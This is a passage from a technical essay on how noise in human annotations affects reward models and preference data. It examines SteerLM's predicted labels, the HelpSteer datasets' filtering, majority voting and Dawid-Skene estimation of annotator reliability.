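For response B, ρ is 0.7, the correct score is 0 and the wrong score is 4. The squared error is 0.3z² + 0.7(4 − z)², which is smallest at z = 2.8, the same average as before. The decomposition adds no new prediction, but it shows that the model's score for each kind of text depends on the error rate for that kind of text. Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, they will hardly affect the most probable score for any kind of text. If they all fall on responses about cooking at altitude, the model may score those responses completely wrong while its overall accuracy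 looks excellent.

Pan and colleagues go further and conclude that ordinary training forces the model to memorise noise. The formula alone doesn't establish this. It describes the expected loss, which depends on how often each kind of label occurs, whereas memorisation concerns individual labels in a finite dataset. The direction of the errors also matters, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a response deserves a 2, and 20% of annotators give it a 1, 20% give it a 3 and the rest give it a 2, the average is still 2.

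Developers also can't calculate ρ(x) from the ratings, because a dataset in which 70% of annotators wrongly give a 4 looks the same as one in which 70% rightly give a 4 and the rest are too harsh. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proved a general version of this limit. When error rates vary from one example to the next, no method can reliably learn the correct answers from noisy labels without some clean labels or strong assumptions.

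One such assumption is that most labels are correct for every text. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that a model that learns to predict the noisy labels well can then also predict the clean ones well, even if error rates differ between texts. The false egg explanation violates this assumption, and no one could tell this from the ratings alone.

The size of a majority doesn't show whether it is right, either. If 100 annotators err independently and each is right 70% of the time, about 70 of them will choose the correct label, and the majority will almost never be wrong. But if 70 of them share a misconception, the vote split is the same and the majority is wrong. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) proved that as a crowd grows, a label's vote share can become an accurate probability that the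 label is right only if nearly everyone is right. Across 39 datasets, the vote share differed from the actual probability by 12 percentage points on average and was usually too low. A predictor that assigns a 70% probability to a rating of 4 has, at best, learned the share of annotators who would choose 4.

A predictor can sometimes correct a shared error by applying what it learned from other ratings. Suppose annotators usually catch false claims about other subjects, and the language model behind the predictor has learned why water boils sooner at altitude. The predictor may then learn that false claims get low scores and apply this to the egg question, particularly if the data contain few ratings of that question. This wouldn't have helped much with the authoritative responses that Hosking and colleagues collected. By their estimate, the crowd missed more than nine in ten of the factual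 errors, so the predictor would have had few low scores for confident errors on any subject to generalise from.

The other solution depends on who supplies the labels. In a second simulation by Abreu and colleagues, experts wrote more about the subjects they knew best, and with enough experts the model could again reach high accuracy. Open Assistant's rule that volunteers should skip replies they couldn't judge similarly favors labels from people who can judge the reply.

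Sending physics questions to physicists would help with misconceptions, but if physicists are also stricter than other raters, the model will learn to give physics responses lower ratings. If the physicists also rated some general responses, developers could at least measure the difference in strictness.

### What prediction can do about the four faults

Each fault on the SteerLM list has a part that prediction can remove and a part that it keeps:

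| Fault | Removable | Not removable |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | A misreading by a few annotators | A misreading that the wording causes in most of them |
| Lack of expertise | Scattered guesses, and mistakes that most other annotators avoid | A misconception that most annotators share |
| Limited command of the language | Occasional misunderstandings that raise some scores and lower others | A shared habit of judging difficult text by its length or fluency |
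| Uneven strictness | Differences between annotators who rate similar responses | The crowd's overall strictness, and differences that follow topic or language |

A model doesn't always remove all the noise it could. If 10% of annotators reverse a 0-to-4 scale, a model that predicts the average score gives 3.6 to responses that deserve a 4 and 0.4 to those that deserve a 0. This keeps the responses in the right order but narrows the range of scores. Using the most probable score instead of the average avoids this.

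Weak language skills can cause either kind of error. An annotator who occasionally misses a word makes errors that are hard to predict from the text. One who can't follow a long answer about tax law may judge it by how thorough it looks. A model can also detect that from the text, so it can learn the same error. How often annotators judge answers this way is an open question.

Training a model to predict ratings works best for reducing noise from annotators' uneven strictness. If developers assign responses at random, differences in strictness have little to do with the text, and even a model with no knowledge of the subject can average them out. But the model learns its common standard from the crowd, so Dong and colleagues' phrase "calibrating scores across annotators" is a weaker claim than it sounds. If the guidelines call for a 3 and 60% of annotators give a 4, SteerLM's predictor will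 learn to give a 4 every time.

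## The SteerLM experiment with predicted labels

Dong and colleagues trained one version of a second language model with the volunteers' scores and another with the predictor's, then looked at which gave better answers. They didn't compare the predictor's scores with correct ones.

### From ratings to a steerable model

The Open Assistant dataset stores each human label as a number between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues used seven attributes (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each score to a whole number from 0 to 9. They then wrote the scores as a line of text that might begin "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

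The researchers trained a language model with 43 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to write this line when given a prompt and a response. The model scores the attributes one at a time, using its earlier scores, so a mistaken score for quality can affect the score for helpfulness. For each attribute, the researchers kept the most probable score.

The researchers used this predictor to relabel the responses, then trained a new copy of the original 43-billion-parameter model on the reverse task, writing a response to a prompt that matches a given line of scores. Bad responses are useful in this training because the model learns from them what low-scoring responses look like. To get a good answer from the trained model, they asked for a 9 for quality and helpfulness and a 0 for everything else.

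Wrong labels matter most at the top of the scale. The false explanation of why eggs cook slowly does little harm if its quality score is 2, but if the score is 9, the model learns to write such explanations when someone asks for high-quality responses.

In the last step, called bootstrapping, the model answers the training prompts with quality set to 9. The predictor scores these answers, and the model trains on the answers and their scores.

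### Scores that were already averages

Each human label in this experiment was an average of more than one rating. OpenAssistant's page for the dataset shows a sample record with a quality score of 0.416 from three ratings. A single rating on a five-point scale can only become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, but ratings of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.4167. The settings that Köpf and colleagues published also call for three reviews of each reply, although the organisers varied the settings during collection.

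Averaging three ratings, the simplest form of denoising, had already reduced the standard deviation of independent errors in the volunteers' scores by about 42%. The predictor could still reduce the random error that remained.

Averaging also changes what the predictor learns about full scores. Suppose 60% of volunteers would give a certain kind of response full marks, and the rest would give it one point less. With one rating per response, full marks would be the most common label. With three ratings, all three volunteers would give full marks only 22% of the time. Exactly two would do so 43% of the time, for an average of 0.917. If the researchers multiplied the average by 9 and rounded, the label in that case would be 8.

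A predictor that keeps the most probable score would then give all these responses an 8, including those that volunteers had rated 9. So the strict volunteers would determine the score, even though most volunteers are lenient. The finished model would also not imitate these responses when someone asks for a 9.

### The ablation

Dong and colleagues ran an ablation, which tests the parts of a method by adding or removing them one at a time. Each version of the model answered the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, which cover subjects such as coding, mathematics, role-play and general knowledge. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from ChatGPT-3.5 and scored both from 1 to 10. Because the order of the answers can affect the scores, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores.

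The paper reports each version's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's total. The last column below shows what the percentages would be if ChatGPT's total had stayed at 646.75 throughout:

| Version | Model's total | ChatGPT's total | Reported percentage | Percentage with ChatGPT's total fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute scores | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| Human scores | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
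| Human scores, high-quality subset | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Predicted scores | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7 | 100.5 |
| More data | 646.00 | 623.25 | 103.7 | 99.9 |
| Bootstrapping | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2 | 101.4 |

Adding the human scores produced by far the largest gain, 16.5 points. Without scores, the model learned to imitate good and bad replies alike. The volunteers' scores were noisy, but they contained most of the information the method needed.

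Replacing human scores with predicted ones added another 4.6 points. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence of denoising.

### The size of the gain

About half of the 4.6-point gain comes from a drop in ChatGPT's score. The model's total rose by 15 points, or 0.19 points per answer, while ChatGPT's fell by 14.25. If ChatGPT's total had stayed the same, the gain would have been about 2.3 points.

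GPT-4 scored both answers together and may have marked ChatGPT's down because the other one was better. The drop would then reflect a real improvement in the model, but the percentage would count that improvement twice, once in each total.

ChatGPT's total also varied considerably for no obvious reason. The paper compares ChatGPT with two versions of LLaMA 30B, an openly available model. ChatGPT scored 650.25 against the first version, which scored 612.75, and 631.50 against the second, which scored 610. That 18.75-point difference in ChatGPT's total is larger than the drop in the ablation, even though GPT-4 scored the two opponents almost equally.

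The next row of the ablation has the same problem. To get more data, the researchers used the predictor to label the 348,600 conversations in Anthropic's dataset, which has no attribute scores, and added a small set of questions about the model's identity. The reported percentage rose by a point even though the model's own total fell by 3.75, because ChatGPT's total fell further.

Dong and colleagues report that repeated evaluations differed by only 0.2% either way. However, these evaluations judged the same answers each time, so they don't show how much the result would change with other prompts or another training run. If the change in the model's score varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the average change would be about 0.22 points. The observed average change, 0.19, is within that margin. The paper doesn't give scores for individual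 prompts, so we can't calculate the actual margin.

### Other explanations for the gain

The two versions may have differed in more than their labels. For the 98.1% version, the researchers trained the model on 3,400 responses with the highest human score for quality. They don't say which responses they used for the version with predicted scores, and there are at least three possibilities:

- **The same 3,400 responses.** These all had the same human score for quality, so the model couldn't learn from that score what separates good responses from bad ones. The predicted scores may have helped just by varying.
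- **A new subset with the highest predicted quality.** The gain could then come from better examples as well as better labels.
- **The whole dataset.** The paper's description of the final model suggests this. The fairer comparison would then be with the 96.2% version, which makes the gain 6.5 points, or 4.7 with ChatGPT's total fixed at 644.

The third possibility is the most favourable to the authors, because it would mean that the reported figure understates the benefit of predicted labels.

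Some of the human scores may also have been missing. Dong and colleagues say each response in the dataset has 13 labels, but the sample record from OpenAssistant has 11, and helpfulness isn't one of them. The predictor scores every response on all seven attributes. If many records lacked a helpfulness score, the predictor would have added one, and the second model would have had more examples of what a 9 for helpfulness means. This benefit would have come from filling in missing scores rather than from reducing noise.

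Longer answers are another possible explanation. The final SteerLM model wrote 1,906 characters per answer on average, 60% more than ChatGPT, and GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher scores. If volunteers also favoured long answers, the predictor could have learned that preference and applied it more consistently than they did. The second model would then write longer answers when asked for a 9, and GPT-4 would score them higher. The paper gives average lengths only for finished models, so we can't check this for the versions in the ablation.

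Dong and colleagues acknowledge GPT-4's preference for length but argue that it had only a slight effect. They use Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a single number for each model. SteerLM led its closest rival by 74 points when GPT-4 judged the answers and by 59 when people did. But the closest rival was a different model in each case. GPT-4 ranked SteerLM just ahead of Guanaco 65B, another model trained on Open Assistant data, while people ranked it just ahead of ChatGPT. Comparing SteerLM with the same opponent each time gives a different picture:

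| Opponent | Average length of its answers | SteerLM's lead, judged by GPT-4 | SteerLM's lead, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1,193 characters | 116 | 59 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1,648 characters | 74 | 63 |

SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT, which wrote much shorter answers, was about twice as large when GPT-4 was the judge as when people were. Its lead over Guanaco hardly changed. We would expect this if GPT-4 rewarded length more than people did. But each rating has a margin of error of almost 90 points, and the two sets of ratings cover different groups of models, so this is only weak evidence.

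The predictor also relabelled its own training data, so it may have memorised some of the human scores. Memorisation would have limited the gain, because a predictor that reproduced every human label would have produced no gain at all.

The ablation does not show that the gain came from correcting any of the four faults on the SteerLM list. For instance, the benchmark is only in English, so it is a poor test of whether the predictor corrected for volunteers' limited command of other languages.

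A direct test would need expert scores and ratings with known errors, both of which this experiment lacked. Experts could score a few hundred Open Assistant replies according to the guidelines. Researchers could then check whether the volunteers' average ratings or the predictions of a model that hadn't trained on those replies were closer to the experts' scores. To distinguish between types of error, researchers could add known errors to the ratings, such as by lowering some volunteers' full scores, and check which ones the model removed.

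### The best case for the authors

Switching to predicted labels brought a gain even with ChatGPT's total fixed, and the human labels they replaced were already averages. Denoising is a plausible explanation, because more consistent labels should help the second model learn what each score means.

The predicted scores also clearly carry some information about the responses. Dong and colleagues gave the finished model 100 provocative prompts and asked for increasingly toxic answers. The average score from an independent toxicity classifier rose from 0.063 when they set toxicity to 0, to 0.104 when they set it to 9. The effect is modest, but the score rose at every step in between.

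The human evaluation is the strongest evidence for the method as a whole. Twelve volunteers with a university education and a background in coding ranked answers from SteerLM 43B, ChatGPT-3.5 and Guanaco 65B. Each volunteer ranked the answers to 20 of the 80 prompts, so every prompt had three rankings. The volunteers didn't know which model wrote each answer, and the researchers shuffled the order of the answers. Agreement between the volunteers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46 (using a version for more than two annotators).

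SteerLM came first, with an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT. Its Elo rating was 1,040, compared with 981 for ChatGPT and 977 for Guanaco, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (951 to 1,126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1,070 for ChatGPT). The result makes it less likely that SteerLM's success was due only to GPT-4's preferences.

The volunteers saw only the final SteerLM model and not a version trained with human scores, so the result isn't evidence that predicted labels are better than human ones. Even the comparison with Guanaco, which learned from much of the same data, doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Guanaco started from a different base model, trained only on the top-rated replies and used no attribute scores. SteerLM also had the extra data and the bootstrapping step.

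### From written scores to numerical ones

NVIDIA soon replaced the predictor that writes its scores as text with a regression model. For HelpSteer, published a month after SteerLM, Wang and colleagues gave a language model a small added component for each attribute, which converts the model's internal representation of a response into a number. They say this worked better but give no figures. One likely advantage is that a regression model can output fractions.

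They simplified the process in other ways too. They used a predictor with 13 billion parameters because early tests with a 70-billion-parameter one showed little benefit. They also dropped bootstrapping, which had brought only minimal gains, consistent with the half point it added in the earlier ablation.

NVIDIA also began using the predictor to add labels that didn't exist before. The published version, *Llama2-13B-SteerLM-RM*, was trained on both datasets and scores nine attributes from 0 to 4, four from Open Assistant and five from HelpSteer. NVIDIA used it to label the Open Assistant conversations, including for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which the Open Assistant volunteers had never rated.

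The added labels were useful. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the Open Assistant conversations with different sets of predicted scores and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10:

| Predicted scores used in training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.29 |
| Open Assistant attributes only | 6.90 |
| HelpSteer attributes only | 7.36 |
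| Both | 7.54 |

A predictor can evidently apply what it learned from one group of annotators to responses they never saw, which is good evidence for using it to label new data. But the experiment doesn't show whether predicted labels are better than human ones. These conversations had no human scores for the HelpSteer attributes. They had human scores for the Open Assistant attributes, but the table doesn't include a model trained on them.

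In HelpSteer2, the predictor became a reward model with five numerical outputs. Wang and colleagues also trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on Open Assistant ratings and tested it on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. This is one of the few outside checks on what a numerical predictor learns from the volunteers' scores. The model rated the better response higher in 91.3% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 59.2% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. The same base model got 80.3% of the hard pairs right when trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, so its low score with the Open Assistant ratings wasn't simply due to a lack of ability.

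The check suggests that a predictor trained on the volunteers' ratings is least reliable when a bad response looks good or the difference between two responses is subtle, which is also where annotators most need correcting. It doesn't show whether the volunteers would have done better or worse than the predictor on the same pairs.

Some later researchers have used SteerLM as a baseline, which tests a different part of it. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) re-implemented it for dialogue and found that the trained model drifted far from its starting point, with a much higher perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model) than a model trained with DPO. *Steerable by Design* (2026) borrowed the format, putting a list of attributes and levels before each question. The researchers already knew which concept had shaped each reply, so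 there were no noisy human ratings to overcome.

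## More annotators, clearer guidelines and discarded labels

A predictor like SteerLM's can only work with the ratings a project already has. Developers can also try to collect better ratings, and NVIDIA's later datasets are the best-documented attempt. These datasets also show how a project can raise agreement between annotators without making the labels more accurate.

### From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2

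For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues hired about 200 annotators in the United States through the contractor Scale AI. The annotators took an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. But only one annotator rated each response, so the dataset can't show how often a second annotator would have agreed.

For HelpSteer2, seven months later, Wang and colleagues made several changes:

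- At least three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it.
- Each annotator rated two responses to the same prompt in sequence.
- The researchers and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear.
- Scale AI removed ratings from annotators it considered untrusted or who often disagreed with others.
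- The researchers excluded prompts that weren't in English or contained code, because they didn't expect the annotators to be competent in either.

These changes address all four faults on the SteerLM list, though the last one, leaving out code, avoids bad ratings of code instead of improving them. A reward model can't learn what good code looks like from a dataset without code.

Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of them must have needed the two extra ratings. Weighted kappa rose in two stages:

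| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After the improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

All of these figures, including those from the first round, are for HelpSteer2. The final filter removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. In total, the contractor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

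### How selection raises agreement

In a conference presentation, Wang and colleagues credit the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 to making sure annotators interpreted the guidelines correctly. Their paper gives a longer list of causes, including removing annotators who often disagreed with others and keeping only the three closest ratings of each response. Both steps raise agreement even if nobody's judgement improves.

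Suppose five annotators rate a response 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0. Keeping only the three closest ratings, 4, 4 and 3, reduces the spread from four points to one and raises the average from 2.4 to 3.67. The annotators still disagree as much as before, and the result is the same whether the response deserves a 4 or a 1.

This rule can produce agreement even from random guesses. If annotators picked scores from 0 to 4 at random, their weighted kappa would be 0. If the project then collected two more random scores whenever the first three differed by more than two points, and kept the closest three of the five, kappa would rise to about 0.67 by our calculation. The final filter wouldn't remove these responses, because any five scores on this scale include three that are within two points of each other.

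The HelpSteer2 annotators weren't guessing. Their kappa was 0.465 in the first round, and about a fifth of responses triggered the extra ratings, compared with the 48% expected from random scores. Selection therefore had less effect than in this example, but the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from selection and how much from clearer guidelines.

The final filter is easier to interpret because it only removed data. It was based on helpfulness scores, and it raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness. Kappa rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. If the filter had mostly removed careless annotators' labels, we would expect agreement to improve more evenly across the four attributes.

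Discarding outliers helps when the outlier is a slip. In their presentation, Wang and colleagues give the example of four 0s and one 4, where keeping the closest three ratings changes the average from 0.8 to 0. The same rule discards a correct 0 when the other four annotators give a 4 to the false explanation of why eggs cook slowly in the mountains. If each annotator has a 70% chance of missing the error and giving a 4, and otherwise gives a 0, the final label is a 4 for 84% of such responses. The three remaining ratings always agree, even when the label is wrong. An annotator whose knowledge of physics often leads them to disagree with the others could also end up on the untrusted list.

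### Reward models trained on the two datasets

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each dataset. Its overall RewardBench score was 66.1 with HelpSteer and 88.8 with HelpSteer2. This is a huge difference, but much more than the labelling had changed:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Prompts | From Scale AI or templates | Over 95% from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
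| Conversations with several turns | None | About 29% |
| Source of responses | One model | Six models and some human writers |
| Average response length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness scores | 0.98 | 1.27 |

A wider range of responses gives a reward model more to learn from, even if the labels are no more accurate. The scores by category suggest that the wider range mattered. The HelpSteer2 model scored slightly lower than the HelpSteer model on ordinary chat pairs (91.3 against 93.3), but much higher on hard chat pairs (80.3 against 59.7). It also scored much higher on safety (92.8 against 56.8) and reasoning (90.7 against 54.9), although the project hadn't focused on either.

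The result for Open Assistant is another reason not to credit the annotators alone. The same base model scored 79.1 when trained on the volunteers' ratings, 13 points more than with HelpSteer, even though HelpSteer's annotators had been screened and trained and reviewers had checked their work. The prompts and responses must therefore have had a large effect on the score.

The researchers also combined the HelpSteer2 model's five attribute scores using weights they had chosen to do well on RewardBench. This probably explains little of the gap, because using the helpfulness score alone would have lowered a larger model's RewardBench score by only one point.

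A cleaner test would be to train two models on HelpSteer2 alone, one on a single randomly chosen rating of each response and the other on the average of several ratings.

### Preferences and specialists

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test. After rating both responses, HelpSteer2's annotators had also marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. Three to five annotators compared each pair and explained their choices in writing.

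The kappa of the raw preferences was 0.489. Keeping only the three closest preferences for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Also dropping the pairs whose preferences averaged roughly zero raised it to 0.878. All three figures come from the same annotations, so the whole increase is due to selection.

Even so, selection seems to have helped the reward model:

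| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All filters | 93.7 |
| Pairs with widely spread preferences put back | 92.7 |
| Those pairs put back, and all annotations used instead of the closest three | 92.3 |

These differences are small, and the researchers picked the version of each model that did best on RewardBench. In another check, they removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, less than half a percent of the data, and the score fell by 0.4. So the drop from 92.7 to 92.3 could easily be noise. The one-point difference between the first two rows is better evidence that the most contentious pairs did some harm.

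In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped using RewardBench because the best models scored above 95% and some answers contained clues to which one was correct. For example, correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems were formatted differently, so a reward model could tell them apart without doing the mathematics.

The project recruited people who could judge subjects that other annotators couldn't, instead of avoiding those subjects. Scale AI supplied annotators who had relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code. A second contractor, Translated, supplied fluent speakers of 13 languages. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, and its kappa is 0.890 after similar filtering. Kappa is almost the same for science questions (0.894) as for general ones (0.896), but this can't show whether the specialists were right more often than generalists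 would have been.

Reward models trained on the new data scored about ten points higher than earlier ones on two harder benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But the dataset is also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covers new subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

Hiring annotators through two contractors may also have added noise. Scale AI's annotators mostly said one response was "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If the contractors' habits explain the difference, a reward model could learn that differences in quality are smaller in languages other than English.

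### One label per comparison

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project used some of the same safeguards as HelpSteer2 but usually collected only one label per comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes how the researchers first did the task themselves, then trained annotators on shared examples and explained their own choices. They held office hours, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the annotators who performed worst. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement without repeating every comparison.

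Annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement from 72% to 77%. These figures may understate the improvement because the researchers made mistakes too.

Suppose that annotators and researchers are equally accurate and err independently. Agreement of 72% implies that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three annotators would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher on only 78% of comparisons, close to the observed 77%. Even perfect labels would match the researchers only 83% of the time. So voting may have removed more than half of the errors even though agreement rose by only five points. If annotators shared some mistakes, voting removed fewer errors than this.

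The researchers also tried discarding doubtful labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Annotators had rated their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but the reward model did better with them than without them. Leaving out annotators with poorer agreement didn't help either.

This and the result from HelpSteer2-Preference can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If training counts every label equally and each one affects the model only slightly, a simple signal-to-noise calculation suggests that extra labels help as long as their accuracy exceeds 50% by more than half as much as the existing labels' accuracy does. For example, when most labels are right 83% of the time, which is 33 points above 50%, labels that are right more than about 67% of the time are worth keeping.

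OpenAI's weakest labels probably passed this test. They agreed 65% of the time with researchers who are right 83% of the time, which implies that the labels were about 73% accurate. The labels on the pairs that Wang and colleagues dropped may have been closer to random, because even the three most similar annotators disagreed widely about those pairs. The projects also differed in model size and kind of response, so this is only one possible explanation.

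### Filtering can leave only the easy cases

People agree most when one response is obviously better. If a project keeps only comparisons with high agreement, it may keep a pair in which one explanation of the egg question is correct and the other is irrelevant, but discard a pair in which both are correct and one is slightly clearer. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns little about the distinctions that matter once the language model is already good.

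Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on OpenAI's summarisation data, using comparisons that several annotators had judged. On one pair, 22 annotators split evenly, while on another all 22 chose the same summary. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons had low agreement, the second's had high agreement, the third's covered a spread of agreement levels, and the fourth's were picked at random.

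The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 other comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then checked how well each model's rewards matched experts' ratings of news summaries. These are rank correlations for the best version of each model:

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
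|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model did best on factual consistency when trained on high-agreement comparisons, perhaps because a summary that contradicts its source is easy to reject. But on the other three qualities the experts rated, it did better when trained on a random sample than on high-agreement comparisons. Training on comparisons with a range of agreement levels gave the best results for coherence and relevance but poor results for factual consistency. There was only one small training set of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

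The low-agreement result supports removing comparisons that people can't settle, but not every comparison that falls short of near-unanimous agreement. Gooding and Mansoor also kept all four training sets the same size, whereas filtering usually leaves a project with less data.

### A second label or a new item

With a fixed budget, developers have to choose between labelling old items again and labelling new ones. OpenAI's researchers mostly chose new items because they wanted to collect as many labels as possible.

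Suppose annotators err independently, training uses the average of an item's labels, and the model can't yet predict much about which items are good. Then a second label on every item adds a fraction of what the same number of first labels on new items would add:

value of a second label / value of a first label on a new item = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between two annotators' labels for the same item. When annotators choose between two responses, r equals kappa if each response is equally likely to be the better one.

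| Agreement on two-way choices | r | Relative value of a second label | Break-even cost of a new item, including its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.5 labels |
| 72% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.6 labels |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 4 labels |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 9 labels |

A second label on the same item is never worth more than a new labelled item at the same price, because the second label only reduces noise, while the new item also gives the model a different example. At OpenAI's 72% agreement rate, a second label is better value only if finding and labelling a new item costs more than 2.6 times as much as another label. When prompts are plentiful and a language model writes the responses, a new item costs little more than its label, so it makes sense to collect one label per item. Repeating labels makes more sense if suitable prompts are scarce or annotators often disagree.

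HelpSteer2's rule of adding annotators only after a strong disagreement is a good compromise. If three annotators already agree on a score, two more can't change the majority, so the money is better spent where the first three ratings are far apart. A project could keep this rule without discarding any ratings, for example by using the median of all five. In the example with 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the median is 3, and all five ratings stay in the data as a record of the disagreement.

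Repeated labels are more valuable in test data than in training data. Suppose one reward model picks the better response five percentage points more often than another. If the test labels are right 83% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the models' errors, the measured difference will be only 3.3 points. Using the majority vote of three such labels raises it to 4.2 points. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers trained on all their labels but used only high-confidence ones to choose between reward models.

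## Methods that estimate which labels or annotators to trust

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, and ordinary training counts every label equally. Developers could do better if they knew which annotators were more accurate or which labels were more likely to be wrong. They seldom know this in advance, so they have to estimate it from the noisy labels themselves, a few verified labels, or other models.

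### Estimating how often each annotator is right

Suppose Ana is right about 90% of comparisons, while Ben and Chloe are each right about 60%. On one pair, Ana prefers response A, and Ben and Chloe prefer response B. If either response was equally likely to be better and the annotators err independently, the probability of these three labels is:

- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better

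The first number is four times the second, so A has a probability of 0.8 even though most of the annotators chose B. It would take six annotators like Ben and Chloe to outweigh Ana.

This calculation needs accuracies that developers rarely have. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a procedure that estimates them together with the correct labels:

1. Guess the correct labels, usually by majority vote.
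2. Work out how often each annotator matches the guesses.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each possible label, as in the example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, giving each possible label as much weight as its current probability, until the estimates stop changing.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe all label many pairs, the majority vote at first gives estimated accuracies of 82%, 76% and 76%, which makes them look more alike than they are. After about six rounds, the procedure starts to favor Ana's label when the other two outvote her. The estimates then slowly approach 90%, 60% and 60%.

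The procedure can do this without any correct labels because accurate annotators agree with other people more often. Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of pairs and with Chloe on 58%, but Ben and Chloe agree with each other on only 52%. For two annotators who err independently:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

With three annotators, this gives three equations and three unknown accuracies. The two solutions are that Ana is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, or that Ana is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Both produce the same pattern of agreement. Starting from the majority vote leads to the first solution.

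The estimates are badly wrong when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Chloe are still right 60% of the time but always make the same errors. Ana agrees with each of them on 58% of pairs, as before, but Ben and Chloe now agree on every pair. The estimates that best fit these labels are 100% accuracy for Ben and Chloe and 58% for Ana. A physicist could lose her influence in the same way if the other annotators all believe that cold air chills the eggshell.

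The full procedure replaces the single accuracy with a table for each annotator. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that annotator j records label k when the correct label is t. If π_t is the share of items whose correct label is t, then:

P(correct label is t) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, k_1) × C_2(t, k_2) × …

where k_1, k_2 and so on are the labels that the annotators recorded. The table can describe habits as well as mistakes. For ratings, it could show that someone often records a 3 when the correct score is 4, which is the full-score fault on the SteerLM list. But a five-point scale needs 25 entries per annotator, so the estimates are unreliable for people who have rated few responses.

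The resulting probabilities also tend to be too high. Singer and colleagues checked them against reference labels for 800 pairs of sentences, each with ten naturally noisy human labels. The procedure's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 16.9 for simple vote shares. When language models did the labelling, the procedure's gap was 8.9 points and that of vote shares was 1.5, possibly because the models shared many mistakes, which the procedure treated as separate evidence.

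### Reliability estimates in preference training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to preference labels. They sorted each annotator's verdict on a pair into three categories (A is better, B is better or a tie), estimated a table for each annotator, and kept the most probable label for each pair. They then trained language models with DPO and two related methods, leaving out pairs whose most probable label was a tie.

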